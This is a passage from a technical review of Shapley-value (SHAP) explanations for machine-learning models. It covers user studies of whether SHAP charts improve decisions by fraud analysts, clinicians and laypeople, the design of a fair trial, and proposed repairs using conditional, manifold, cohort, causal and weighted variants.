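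The true share is probably higher, because the search terms included "user test" and "human evaluation" but not "user study", and the search did not cover the main text of the papers. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five evaluated its method with users. Both counts cover every kind of explanation, not just Shapley values.

Many of the 128 studies were also weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and many only asked participants whether they found the method explainable. Studies of SHAP often rely on opinions too. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that SHAP-based reports increased their trust in a model's predictions, but the survey did not measure whether the reports improved their diagnoses. *Explainable AI for Equitable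 Nurse Scheduling* reports higher satisfaction among nurses who looked at SHAP explanations more often. Satisfied nurses may have been more willing to look, and the study did not check whether the nurses understood what they saw.

### What researchers measure instead

Most researchers evaluate explanations with calculations that need no human participants. A common one, the deletion test, removes features in order of importance and records how quickly the prediction changes. Suppose a prediction is 9 points above average because three features add 5, 3 and 1 points. Replacing them with their averages in that order leaves the prediction 4, 1 and then 0 points above average, while the reverse order leaves it 8, 5 and then 0 points above. The first ranking scores better because the prediction falls faster. An insertion test instead restores the features one at a time.

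Chen and colleagues' loan experiment was a deletion test. The main weakness of such tests is that they need a rule for filling in deleted features, as Shapley values do, so scores that use the same rule as the test have an advantage.

Other measures use only the scores. Sparsity measures how concentrated the credit is on a few features, on the assumption that people find short explanations easier to follow. One version divides the sum of the absolute scores by the square root of the sum of their squares. Scores of 9, 0 and 0 give 1, while scores of 3, 3 and 3 give 1.73, so a lower number means a sparser explanation. Sensitivity measures how much the scores change when the input changes slightly, and contrastivity measures how much they change when the input changes enough to reverse the decision.

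In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether more accurate explanations help people understand a model. They simulated an AI that classified graphs by the shape of one section, and highlighted the section it had supposedly used. The highlighting overlapped with the true section by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, 200 participants tried to predict the AI's classifications.

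People made worse predictions when the highlighting was 70% correct than when it was 100% correct, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect highlighting, only some participants predicted well above chance, and some of the accurate ones gave the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. The highlights resembled feature attributions but were not Shapley values. Still, the results suggest that large errors in an explanation worsen people's predictions, while a small gain on a technical measure may not help.

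### The first trials

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) tested whether SHAP charts help people judge if a classifier's alerts are correct. Participants always saw the flagged case and the model's confidence score, and for some cases they also saw a SHAP chart. The charts influenced how participants reasoned, but there was no significant difference in their performance.

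Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging Common Interpretability Assumptions in Feature Attribution Explanations*, included a placebo explanation, which looks plausible but carries no useful information. This helps to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of seeing any explanation at all. They found that feature attributions helped only marginally and sometimes led to worse decisions.

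*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations in a real workplace. Fraud analysts reviewed transactions with only the data, then with a model's score added, and finally with the score and an explanation from SHAP or one of two other methods. The analysts were more accurate with explanations than with just the data and score, but they were most accurate, and slowest, with only the data.

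*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up study closer to the analysts' normal work, found no evidence that the explanations added anything useful. The analysts commonly said they wanted explanations they could easily check against other data or their team's usual reasoning.

### Eight kinds of Shapley value

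*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva et al., 2026) reports the most detailed trial. It compared eight ways of filling in unknown features, using the same charts for all of them. The 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from one private dataset of card payments and four public datasets covering maternal health, income and two kinds of credit.

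Participants saw the model's risk score, and a bar chart and short written summary of the four largest attributions. They could also look up the case's data. They then decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing. Each person reviewed cases under different conditions in random order, including some with no explanation, and did not know which kind of Shapley value they were seeing.

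The results are odds ratios. The odds of a correct decision are the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong, and a ratio of 1 means the explanation did not change the odds. For confidence, the odds are of choosing a higher rating. The first two columns of results compare each version with no explanation, and the last compares its clarity with the average. The 95% intervals in brackets are calculated from the reported standard errors.

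| How unknown features are filled in | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Rated clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0.99 (0.68–1.44) | 1.58 (1.23–2.02) | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual (from altered cases with a different outcome) | 1.02 (0.69–1.50) | 1.55 (1.20–2.00) | 1.25 |
| Mean baseline | 1.05 (0.71–1.55) | 1.49 (1.16–1.91) | 1.17 |
| Filtered (from cases with chosen model outputs) | 0.79 (0.54–1.15) | 1.30 (1.02–1.65) | 0.68 |
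| Zero baseline | 1.04 (0.71–1.52) | 1.20 (0.94–1.53) | 0.57 |
| Each feature drawn separately | 1.19 (0.81–1.74) | 1.20 (0.92–1.56) | 1.52 |
| Marginal | 0.76 (0.53–1.09) | 1.11 (0.87–1.42) | 1.18 |
| Uniform | 0.84 (0.58–1.22) | 1.02 (0.79–1.31) | 0.79 |

No version reliably improved accuracy, but the intervals are wide. If people were right 70% of the time without an explanation, the interval for their accuracy with the conditional version would run from 61% to 77%. The trial therefore can't rule out a moderate benefit or a moderate harm.

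The evidence that explanations raise confidence is stronger. The increases for the conditional, counterfactual and mean-baseline versions remain significant after a standard correction for testing eight versions. But the marginal version, which the most popular software computes, had no clear effect, so Oliveira e Silva and colleagues overstate when they write that explanations "consistently" raised confidence.

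They also warn of automation bias, which means relying too readily on a machine's advice. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a reason to suspect it, but a direct test would count how often people accepted the model's wrong predictions with and without an explanation. In the trial, people were much more likely to be wrong when the model's score was further from the truth. They may have been following the score, or the same cases may have been hard for both people and the model.

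The explanations were approximations, produced by neural networks that the researchers trained to estimate each kind of Shapley value quickly and by the same method. For most versions, the network's top feature matched that of a slower, more thorough calculation in 80–90% of cases, but the match rate was only 63% for the conditional version and 53% for the counterfactual version. These two versions raised people's confidence the most, so an explanation evidently doesn't have to be accurate to make people more confident.

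Participants tended to find the filtered version confusing, even though it resembles Merrick and Taly's advice to compare a rejected applicant with accepted ones. The trial wasn't a fair test of their proposal, because they wanted users to choose the comparison group themselves, and participants could not.

The standard technical measures did not predict people's ratings. The filtered version was the best of the eight on sparsity, contrastivity and the insertion test, and the zero baseline was the best on the deletion test, but both were among the three versions that people found most confusing. The version people found clearest, which samples each feature separately, was not the best on any of the measures described here. When the researchers compared individual cases, none of the measures was associated with greater clarity or confidence, and sparser explanations were associated with lower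 confidence. The result for sparsity may be partly because the interface always showed four bars, so a sparser explanation did not give people less to read.

Five of the seven researchers work at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software. Two of them, Sérgio Jesus and Pedro Bizarro, also worked on both earlier fraud studies, so much of the evidence from professional analysts comes from one group. But Feedzai supplies explanations to its customers, so it has little obvious reason to report that they don't help. Others can check the analysis because the researchers have released the code and all 3,735 reviews, though not the payment data.

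### Where the extra confidence comes from

Two other experiments suggest that people get most of the useful information from the prediction itself. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose substantially to 49.8% when they saw the answer, and was 48.8% after they saw the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer but rose when they saw the explanation.

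*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model made people follow the AI more often, but the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for correct ones, so accuracy did not improve. Both experiments found that explanations were more persuasive than helpful, though neither shows how Shapley values would perform.

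People may become more confident when a SHAP chart agrees with what they already believe. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) describes a field experiment in which some counsellors saw the six features that SHAP ranked highest before making a risk assessment. The researchers compared cases where these features overlapped with what counsellors considered strong causes to cases where they didn't, and concluded that the explanations encouraged confirmation bias.

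Interviews with heart specialists in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* suggest how this could happen. Many liked the SHAP charts because the features fitted their clinical experience. One said of the top feature, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." Another said they did not know what a SHAP value was. A familiar feature at the top of the chart is some evidence that the model is sensible in general, but much weaker evidence that it is right about a particular patient, because the same feature could rank first in a wrong prediction.

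### A positive result in lung cancer

Some medical trials have found improvements. Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, studied 20 physicians, half of them lung cancer specialists. Each assessed 10 real patients who had received immunotherapy, predicting whether the treatment would control the disease and how long the patient would live. They made these predictions first from the clinical data and any available scans, then again with a model's predictions and SHAP charts as well.

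With this help, their accuracy in predicting disease control rose from 57% to 65%. They correctly identified 87% of the patients whose disease was controlled, up from 72%. Specialists and non-specialists both got better at identifying these patients, and the two groups agreed with each other more often. The study used real patients with known outcomes, so it is more relevant to medical practice than most experiments with online volunteers.

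However, treatment controlled the disease in 65 of the 100 patients, so a physician who predicted success for everyone would also have been right 65% of the time. The reported figures imply that, before seeing the tool, the physicians correctly identified roughly 29% of the patients whose disease was not controlled, and roughly 24% afterwards. Much of the gain thus came from predicting success more often. The share of correct survival time predictions rose from 16.5% to 22.5%, but choosing at random among the five possible answers would be right 20% of the time.

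The study also can't show whether the SHAP charts contributed to the improvement, because physicians received the predictions and the charts together and had a second chance to think about each patient. Physicians adopted 74.5% of the tool's correct suggestions, but specialists followed 72.2% of its incorrect ones and non-specialists 63.6%. This suggests the charts were not very effective at helping physicians recognise the model's mistakes.

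The same problem can affect reviews of medical trials. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* counts 34 studies that measured effects on clinical decisions, of which 23 reported better diagnostic performance and four found no significant change. One of the gains it cites, from 82.5% to 88.5%, came from AI assistance that included an explanation, so the assistance might have produced it without the explanation. These studies concern medical images and various kinds of explanation, so they provide little evidence about Shapley values for tabular data.

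### An adapted version that helped

In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) did separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. They asked 421 people to estimate the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with a model's prediction. Some people saw only the prediction, some also saw SHAP values, and some also saw SHAP values with certain features highlighted. The researchers registered their plan in advance and paid larger bonuses for more accurate estimates.

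The highlighting came from an adapted Shapley calculation. Guo and colleagues changed the payoff from the model's average output to how much that output could improve on the decisions people make without the model. A feature scores highly if it gives the model information that people have not already used. To estimate this, the researchers first collected price estimates from a separate group of people.

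They also made sure that one model could use information that people could make little use of. They disguised two of the six features, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, by renaming them "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and changing their scales. With this model, people reduced their average error by the following amounts.

| What people saw | Reduction in error (percentage points) | 95% interval |
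|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 5.96 | 5.50–6.42 |
| Prediction and SHAP | 5.88 | 5.47–6.28 |
| Prediction, SHAP and highlighting | 6.94 | 6.50–7.38 |

Ordinary SHAP values made almost no difference. This result is more informative than the fraud trial's wide intervals because it makes a benefit of more than about half a percentage point unlikely in this task. Adding the highlighting reduced the error by about one more point.

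The benefit depended on the model. A second, equally accurate model used only the four features that people could understand. With that model, the group that saw highlighting reduced its error by 5.31 points. The average reduction across all three groups was 5.96 points, so the other two must have averaged more, about 6.3 points if the groups were similar in size. This makes it less likely that highlighting helps just by drawing attention to the chart, though a group with randomly chosen highlights would have tested that directly.

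Guo and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept because they deliberately gave the model information that people lacked. They also say their method does not solve the theoretical problems with SHAP that Huang and Marques-Silva identified. The highlighting helped because it pointed to information people were missing, which is different from describing the model more accurately.

### Can the scores be right if they don't help?

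Shapley values describe a model's output, but whether a decision is good depends on what happens in the world. Suppose a model flags a card payment because it is large and comes from a new device, and the Shapley values correctly attribute the flag to those two features. An analyst who can already see both facts learns why the model flagged the payment, but not whether the cardholder made it. The explanation helps only if the analyst has information that the model lacks, for example that the customer has just bought a car and a new phone.

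Inaccurate scores can improve people's decisions, and accurate ones may have no effect. Suppose a model is right in 75 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and someone accepts 80% of its correct predictions and 60% of its wrong ones. They make 60 correct decisions by following the model and 10 by overruling it, for a total of 70. If a persuasive but meaningless chart leads them to accept 90% of the correct predictions and 70% of the wrong ones, they make 67.5 correct decisions by following the model and 7.5 by overruling it, for a total of 75. Their overall accuracy rises even though they catch fewer of the model's mistakes.

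A trial that finds no improvement in people's decisions is therefore weak evidence against the mathematics of the scores. It also doesn't show that the scores are useless for other purposes, such as finding errors in a model before anyone uses it. But it is evidence against the claim that giving people SHAP charts will improve their decisions, and a proof that the scores satisfy the axioms doesn't change that.

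### What a fair test would need

A fair test would compare at least four groups.

| Group | What people see | What comparing it with the previous group shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The case | |
| 2 | The case and the prediction | Whether the prediction helps |
| 3 | The case, the prediction and a placebo chart | Whether any chart changes decisions |
| 4 | The case, the prediction and a Shapley chart | Whether the scores themselves help |

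The placebo could be a chart from a different case. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a recent experiment with radiology tasks, used a similar design for another kind of explanation. It randomly assigned physicians to receive no advice, a language model's standard output, or one of two more detailed formats.

The charts in the third and fourth groups should look alike. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), members of the public and medical students preferred another method's explanations to SHAP's, but apparently mainly because they preferred text to charts. The researchers should also check the displayed scores against a more exact calculation and tell participants what the comparison group is. Otherwise, a poor result could come from inaccurate scores or from participants not knowing the comparison group.

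People also need a chance to catch mistakes. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes a task in which participants predicted whether 15 students would drop out, with advice that was wrong for four of them. A trial like this can measure separately how often people follow correct and incorrect advice. It should also compare their confidence in right and wrong decisions, since an explanation could be useful if it made people less sure of their mistakes. Participants should be people who do the job and can use what they know about a case beyond the model's data.

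Finally, the trial has to be large enough. It needs about 1,250 independent decisions in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 70% to 75%. Divided evenly, the 3,735 reviews in the fraud company's trial come to about 415 for each of its nine conditions. Testing one or two versions of the Shapley value instead of eight would have given a much clearer answer with the same number of reviews.

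## Can a better distribution or causal knowledge repair the scores?

Several proposed repairs keep the Shapley formula but change its inputs. Some replace the rule for filling in the values of unknown features. Others use knowledge of which features cause which, either to rule out some orders in which features are added or to change the payoffs.

The model that outputs feature 1 and ignores feature 2 is a useful test for all of the proposed repairs. Suppose half the population has each feature, and 90% of the people with either one also have the other. For a person with both, the marginal scores are 0.5 for feature 1 and 0 for feature 2, and the conditional scores are 0.3 and 0.2.

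### Estimating the conditional averages

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, but Kernel SHAP calculates marginal ones. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) extends Kernel SHAP to estimate the conditional ones. For each coalition, the analyst estimates how the unknown features vary among people who share the known values, draws values for them from that distribution, runs the model and averages the outputs. To estimate the distribution, the analyst can assume that all the features follow a joint normal distribution, which gives a simple formula for the conditional distributions, or use the training records, giving more weight to those whose known features are close to the person's.

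Aas and colleagues report that, when features are dependent, their approximations are closer to the true Shapley values than Kernel SHAP's are, for both linear and non-linear models. They treat the conditional scores as the true ones, so this result can't show which kind of score is right.

Frye and colleagues developed two methods meant to also work for complex data such as images. The first trains a neural network to generate plausible values for the missing features. The second trains a surrogate model to predict the original model's output from whichever features are known. During training, the researchers hide random sets of features and penalise the squared difference between the surrogate's prediction and the original model's output. The prediction that minimises this penalty is the average output among people who share the known values, which is the conditional payoff.

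They used the same squared error to compare the methods on test data.

| Dataset | Marginal draws | Generated values | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.044 |
| Abalone | 0.065 | 0.029 | 0.020 |
| Census income | 0.034 | 0.030 | 0.025 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.045 | 0.026 | 0.012 |

No method can reach zero error, because a few features don't fully determine the model's output. The drug data has only ten yes-or-no features, so Frye and colleagues could also calculate the conditional payoffs directly from matching records. These had an error of 0.0436, barely lower than the surrogate's 0.0441. The comparison with marginal draws is less informative, because the error measure is designed to favor conditional payoffs.

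The surrogate was the most accurate method on every dataset and needed about a tenth as many runs of the original model as the generator. But each model needs its own surrogate, while one generator can be used for many models trained on the same data.

Conditional estimates also removed some strange global scores. Frye and colleagues average each feature's Shapley values for the correct class, so the global scores add up to a measure of the model's accuracy. One of their models predicted the age of abalone, a shellfish, from closely related weights and lengths. The marginal rule gave one feature a large negative score, as if it made the model less accurate, whereas the conditional scores were positive.

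Conditional estimation avoids unrealistic inputs, but the ignored feature in the two-feature example still scores 0.2.

### Discarding unrealistic inputs

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, start from marginal scores instead. Their method, ManifoldShap, requires the analyst to define a region $Z$ of realistic inputs. In its simplest form, it fills in the unknown features as the marginal rule does, discards any combination outside the region, and averages the model's output over the rest:

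$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid (x_S,X_{\bar S})\in Z\big]$$

The analyst can define the region by training a classifier to distinguish real records from altered ones, or by estimating the data's density and excluding inputs where it falls below a chosen minimum. The model's behavior outside the region then cannot affect the scores.

In one test, two features had a correlation of 0.85, and the model's output was equal to the first. The second feature, which the model ignored, ranked first for more than 30% of 500 data points under the conditional rule, 4% under ManifoldShap and none under the marginal rule. In a second test, the model was changed to use the second feature as well, but only outside a region containing 99.9% of the data. That feature then ranked first for more than half the points under the marginal rule and about 10% under ManifoldShap.

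Taufiq and colleagues also tested a deliberately deceptive model on records of 6,172 criminal defendants. It used only race for realistic inputs and only two irrelevant columns for unrealistic ones. They made the irrelevant columns correlate with race so the conditional rule would credit them too. Under both the marginal and conditional rules, an irrelevant column ranked first more often than race did. Under ManifoldShap, race ranked first for most defendants and neither irrelevant column ever did.

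However, the scores depend on how the analyst draws the region. In the two-feature example, 5% of people have only feature 1 and another 5% have only feature 2. If the region includes them, ManifoldShap gives the marginal scores of 0.5 and 0. If the analyst leaves them out as too rare, each feature determines the other, and both score 0.25. Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller region better protects the scores from the model's behaviour on strange inputs, but makes them less informative about how the model responds to each feature. This loss is greatest when the features are so closely related that realistic inputs fill only a small part of the possible range.

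### Using only real records

*Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2020) avoids invented inputs. The analyst first decides, for each feature, how close another record must be to count as similar to the person's. A coalition's payoff is the average prediction for the records that are similar on every feature in it. This group, or cohort, includes everyone when the coalition is empty and narrows as features are added. A feature's score is the average change in the cohort's mean prediction when that feature joins. The analyst needs only the data, the model's predictions for it and the similarity rule.

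Mase and colleagues compared cohort scores with baseline scores for one of 506 areas in a dataset of Boston house prices, using the average of every feature as the baseline. Crime had the highest baseline score but one of the lowest cohort scores. They trace the difference to an invented input whose combination of crime rate and lot size is unlike any in the data. The model predicted a price of 14.17 for this input, about half the 28.38 it predicted for the real area, and this unreliable prediction probably inflated the baseline score for crime.

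A drawback of cohort scores is that they can be high for a feature the model hardly uses, such as the proportion of land zoned for large lots. For the same area, this feature had a baseline score of zero but one of the highest cohort scores, because areas with many large lots differed from the rest in other ways that the model did use.

If "similar" means an exact match, cohort scores are the same as conditional scores calculated directly from the data, so the ignored feature in the two-feature example again scores 0.2. When no other record shares any of the person's exact values, exact matching gives all features equal credit, and looser matching helps. But looser matching makes the scores depend on how loose it is. The scores then add up to the average prediction for similar people minus the overall average, and the average for similar people may differ from this person's own prediction.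 A cohort can also contain very few records. Mase and colleagues concede that their method does not escape Kumar and colleagues' catch-22, and that a large score for a protected feature would not prove redlining without further investigation.

### Treating correlated features as a group

Another way to deal with shared credit is to combine the Shapley values of dependent features and explain the output by group, as Aas and colleagues propose. The analyst can add up the members' scores or treat the group as a single player from the start, and the results can differ. In the earlier example with the output $12x_Ax_B$ and a copy of $B$, the conditional scores were 8 for $A$ and 2 each for $B$ and its copy. Adding the last two gives 4, while treating them as one player gives 6, the same score $B$ had without the copy.

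Grouping can also remove the difference between marginal and conditional scores. If each group is treated as a single player and the groups are independent, knowing one group reveals nothing about the rest, so both rules give the same scores. But the explanation is less detailed. In the two-feature example, the pair would get a single score of 0.5, which would not show that the model ignores one of the features. Real features seldom fall into fully independent groups, so whoever groups them must also decide how much correlation between groups to accept.

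### Letting causes join first

In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) keep the conditional payoffs but average only over orders in which known causes join before their effects. Their scores satisfy efficiency, additivity and the null-player axiom, but not symmetry. Partial causal knowledge is enough to use the method. For example, knowing only that age comes before education rules out half the orders.

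In the two-feature example, only one order remains, so the scores are one of the two pairs that Rozenfeld averaged. Features 1 and 2 get 0.5 and 0 if feature 1 causes feature 2, and 0.1 and 0.4 if feature 2 causes feature 1. In the second case, feature 2 gets most of the credit because it affects feature 1, even though the model does not use feature 2.

Frye and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, race and native country before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small score when they averaged over all orders, but the largest score of any feature when they averaged only over orders that kept those four first. Sex predicts a good deal about marital status, occupation and working hours, which in turn predict income.

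For a question about discrimination, they reversed the order. They simulated two sets of university admissions in which women applied more often to the more competitive department. In the fair set, this was the only reason men did better. In the unfair set, men also benefited from referrals that the data did not record. The admission rates were similar, at 62% for men and 38% for women in the fair set and 64% and 36% in the unfair one. When department joined before gender, gender scored about zero in the fair set but not in the unfair set.

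This test works only if the choice of department is an acceptable explanation for the gap. In the redlining version of the two-feature example, feature 1 is the applicant's district and feature 2 is membership of a protected group. Group membership scores 0.4 if it joins first, but 0 if an auditor accepts the district as a legitimate reason and lets it join first. The choice of order therefore includes a judgement about what counts as discrimination, and a lender and a regulator could disagree about that.

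The order in which features are added is less open to dispute when they are measurements over time. Frye and colleagues trained a model to detect epileptic seizures from one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 readings. The asymmetric scores, which here added earlier readings first, fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 readings, while ordinary Shapley values spread the credit across the whole recording. As a check, they trained separate models on longer and longer parts of the recordings, and the accuracy of these models closely followed the running total of the asymmetric scores.

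Causal order only partly solves the problem of duplicated features. Kumar and colleagues write that if a copy is known to be an effect of the original, adding it leaves the other features' asymmetric scores unchanged. This is not true in general. Suppose the output is $12x_Ax_B$ and $C$ is a copy of $B$ that must follow it. The permitted orders are $ABC$, $BAC$ and $BCA$. $A$ comes after $B$ in two of the three, so the average scores are 8 for $A$, 4 for $B$ and 0 for $C$. Without the copy, $A$ and $B$ would each score 6. Those scores would stay the same if the copy also had to follow $A$.

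### Intervening on a causal graph

Tom Heskes and colleagues propose a different use of causal knowledge in *Causal Shapley Values*. They average over every order, as Shapley did, but change the payoffs. Instead of asking what the model outputs for people who happen to have certain values, they ask what it would output on average if someone set those values from outside and let the effects spread to the other features:

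$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\big]$$

Janzing and colleagues use the same notation but treat the inputs as numbers entered into a program, so changing one has no effect on the others. In Heskes and colleagues' version, changing the season also changes the temperature.

In the two-feature example, if feature 1 causes feature 2 or a third factor causes both, setting feature 2 does not affect feature 1, so the expected output stays at 0.5 and the scores are 0.5 and 0. If feature 2 causes feature 1, setting feature 2 raises the expected output to 0.9, so the scores are 0.3 and 0.2. The table compares the main methods.

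| Method | 1 causes 2 | 2 causes 1 | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| Conditional, or cohort with exact matches | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.2 |
| ManifoldShap, all combinations included | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| ManifoldShap, rare combinations left out | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Asymmetric | 0.5, 0 | 0.1, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.2 |
| Causal | 0.5, 0 | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5, 0 |

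In the last column, the asymmetric method has no cause to put first, so it gives the conditional scores. Heskes and colleagues consider this a mistake, because changing feature 2 would not affect feature 1 or the output.

Their method also divides each score into a direct effect, which comes from the model's use of the feature, and an indirect effect, which comes through other features. When feature 2 causes feature 1, the 0.3 for feature 1 is entirely direct and the 0.2 for feature 2 is entirely indirect. This partly answers the complaint that the scores credit unused features, since the reader can see that the model does not use feature 2.

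Heskes and colleagues tried the method on a model of daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They assumed that the season affects the weather and compared two days in 2012 with temperatures of about 13°C, which is cool for October and mild for December. The model predicted similar numbers of rentals, 6,117 for the October day and 6,241 for the December day. The marginal scores were nearly the same for both days and attributed the predictions mainly to temperature. The asymmetric scores gave most of the weight to the season, and the causal scores gave weight to both season and temperature.

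They suggest that people may prefer the asymmetric version for events with a clear order in time, because people tend to blame or credit the root cause. They did not test either version on people, and they call for user studies.

Asymmetric scores are also more fragile. Suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two independent features is present, and each is present half the time. Knowing one feature leaves the expected output at 0.5, and knowing both determines it. When the output is 1, each feature scores 0.25. If the analyst adds an arrow with zero strength from feature 1 to feature 2, the asymmetric scores change to 0 and 0.5, because feature 2 must be added after feature 1. The causal scores stay the same, since an arrow with no effect doesn't change any payoff.

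Causal scores require more information from the analyst, who must supply at least a partial causal order. For correlated features with no order between them, the analyst must also say whether a common cause explains the correlation or the features affect each other. *shapr* (2025) describes a software package for R and Python that requires users to specify both to compute causal scores.

### Adding weights to the causal order

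*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines a causal order with a weight for each feature. As in the asymmetric method, the causal order rules out some of the sequences in which features can join. Among the rest, sequences in which features with larger weights join later tend to count more. If the weights are equal, all permitted sequences count equally. There are usually too many permitted sequences to list, so an algorithm samples them by repeatedly swapping adjacent features whose relative order the causal order doesn't fix.

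Suppose either feature in the two-feature example can come first, but feature 2 has three times the weight of feature 1. Feature 2 then joins last three quarters of the time. With conditional payoffs, the scores are $\tfrac34(0.5)+\tfrac14(0.1)=0.4$ for feature 1 and $\tfrac34(0)+\tfrac14(0.4)=0.1$ for feature 2.

Weights make the most sense when people divide payments for training data, where some sources are less trustworthy or carry more legal risk. A particular weight for someone's age is harder to justify. Lee and colleagues also use the weights to identify fragile scores. In a model of income, they varied each feature's weight from 1/256 to 256 while keeping the others at 1. The scores for native country and relationship status changed the most, while the score for marital status was fairly stable.

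Lee and colleagues also tested how much the scores depend on the causal order. They compared the simple order from Frye and colleagues' census experiment with a more detailed one that included relations suggested by AI, such as education coming before occupation. The scores differed noticeably between the two. Adding or removing a single arrow in the detailed version usually shifted the scores by less than 5% overall, but a few arrows had much larger effects. Lee and colleagues think the scores should sometimes change when the assumed causal order changes, so they do not regard this sensitivity as a defect. They recommend using the test to find the arrows that most need checking.

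### The price of the extra information

Kumar and colleagues consider the sensitivity of asymmetric scores to prior causal knowledge a significant limitation. Rozenfeld replies that marginal and conditional scores also rest on causal assumptions, but unstated ones. On this view, it is better to state the assumptions.

That is a good reason to write the assumption down, but it doesn't help an analyst who has no evidence for it. All three causal stories in the table fit the same data on the two features, so more records of the same kind could not show which column is correct. Frye and colleagues accept that incorrect causal information would cancel their method's benefits and ask users to have an expert check that information. Heskes and colleagues add that even a complete causal graph is not always enough to calculate the effect of an intervention from observed data.

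Methods without a causal graph require the analyst to choose something else, such as a model of the conditional distribution, a boundary for realistic inputs or a rule for similarity. Two competent analysts could choose differently and report different scores for the same prediction.

None of these methods makes a person's scores the same in every population. In the two-feature example, if 80% of people had feature 1 instead of 50%, the average output would rise from 0.5 to 0.8. The total credit to divide would fall from 0.5 to 0.2, however the method divided it. (ManifoldShap uses the average within its region, which also depends on the population.)

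The ranking can change even if the average prediction does not. In the earlier model that requires two independent features, the features scored 0.72 and 0.12 when they occurred in 20% and 80% of the population, and swapping the frequencies swapped the scores. Conditional estimates, exact-match cohorts and causal payoffs all give the same scores as the marginal rule here, because the features are independent and neither affects the other. ManifoldShap does too if its region includes every combination of the features. Adding feature 1 first changes the scores to 0.64 and 0.2 in one population and 0.04 and 0.8 in the other, so the ranking still reverses. Treating the features as one group gives a score of 0.84 in both populations, but this avoids the reversal only by not ranking the features.

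## Would another scoring rule, or fuller disclosure, do better?

Some researchers have changed how a score combines a feature's contributions, or replaced the average output with a different payoff. Others keep the scores but change the information people get with them. Applying a new rule to the model that requires two independent features is a quick way to check whether the rule depends on the population. When the features occur in 20% and 80% of people, their Shapley values are 0.72 and 0.12, and swapping the frequencies swaps the values.

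### Unequal weights

Let $\Delta_j(i)$ be the average amount that feature $i$ adds when it is the $j$-th of $d$ features to join. The Shapley value is the plain average of these amounts. Kwon and Zou (2022), in *WeightedSHAP*, let the weights differ:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{j=1}^{d}w_j\,\Delta_j(i),\qquad w_j\ge0,\quad \sum_j w_j=1$$

Weighting the positions unequally breaks the efficiency axiom. An example is the model that outputs feature 1 and ignores feature 2, where 90% of the people with either feature have both. With conditional payoffs, feature 1 adds 0.5 if it joins first and 0.1 if it joins last, and feature 2 adds 0.4 or 0. Equal weights give the Shapley values, 0.3 and 0.2. Putting all the weight on the last position gives 0.1 and 0, so the ignored feature gets no credit, but the scores no longer add up to the 0.5 by which the prediction exceeds the average. Kwon and Zou consider this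 a small loss, because multiplying every score by the same number would also break efficiency but leave the ranking unchanged. The loss matters more to a reader who wants to know how much of the difference each feature accounts for.

WeightedSHAP chooses the weights that give the lowest value of a performance measure. Features become known one at a time, from the highest absolute score to the lowest, and the measure adds up the gaps at each step between the model's prediction and its expected output given the features known so far.

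Suppose a model outputs $1.5x_1+x_2$, both features follow a standard normal distribution with a correlation of 0.6, and a person has $x_1=-1$ and $x_2=2$. The prediction is 0.5. Knowing only feature 1 gives an expected output of −2.1, which is off by 2.6. Knowing only feature 2 gives 3.8, which is off by 3.3. The measure ranks feature 1 first, but the Shapley values are −2.7 and 3.2, which put feature 2 first. Counting only what each feature adds when it comes last gives −3.3 and 2.6, which put feature 1 first. With two features, this always gives the same order as the measure, because the amount one feature adds last is the error that remains when only the other is known. Whether feature 1 is more important here is debatable, since knowing it alone gives an expected output with the wrong sign.

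With many features, it is hard to estimate what a feature contributes when it is added last. Kwon and Zou simulated a linear model with 100 features and a correlation of 0.6 between each pair.

| Weights | Performance measure (lower is better) | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Last position only | 1.49 | 9.23 |
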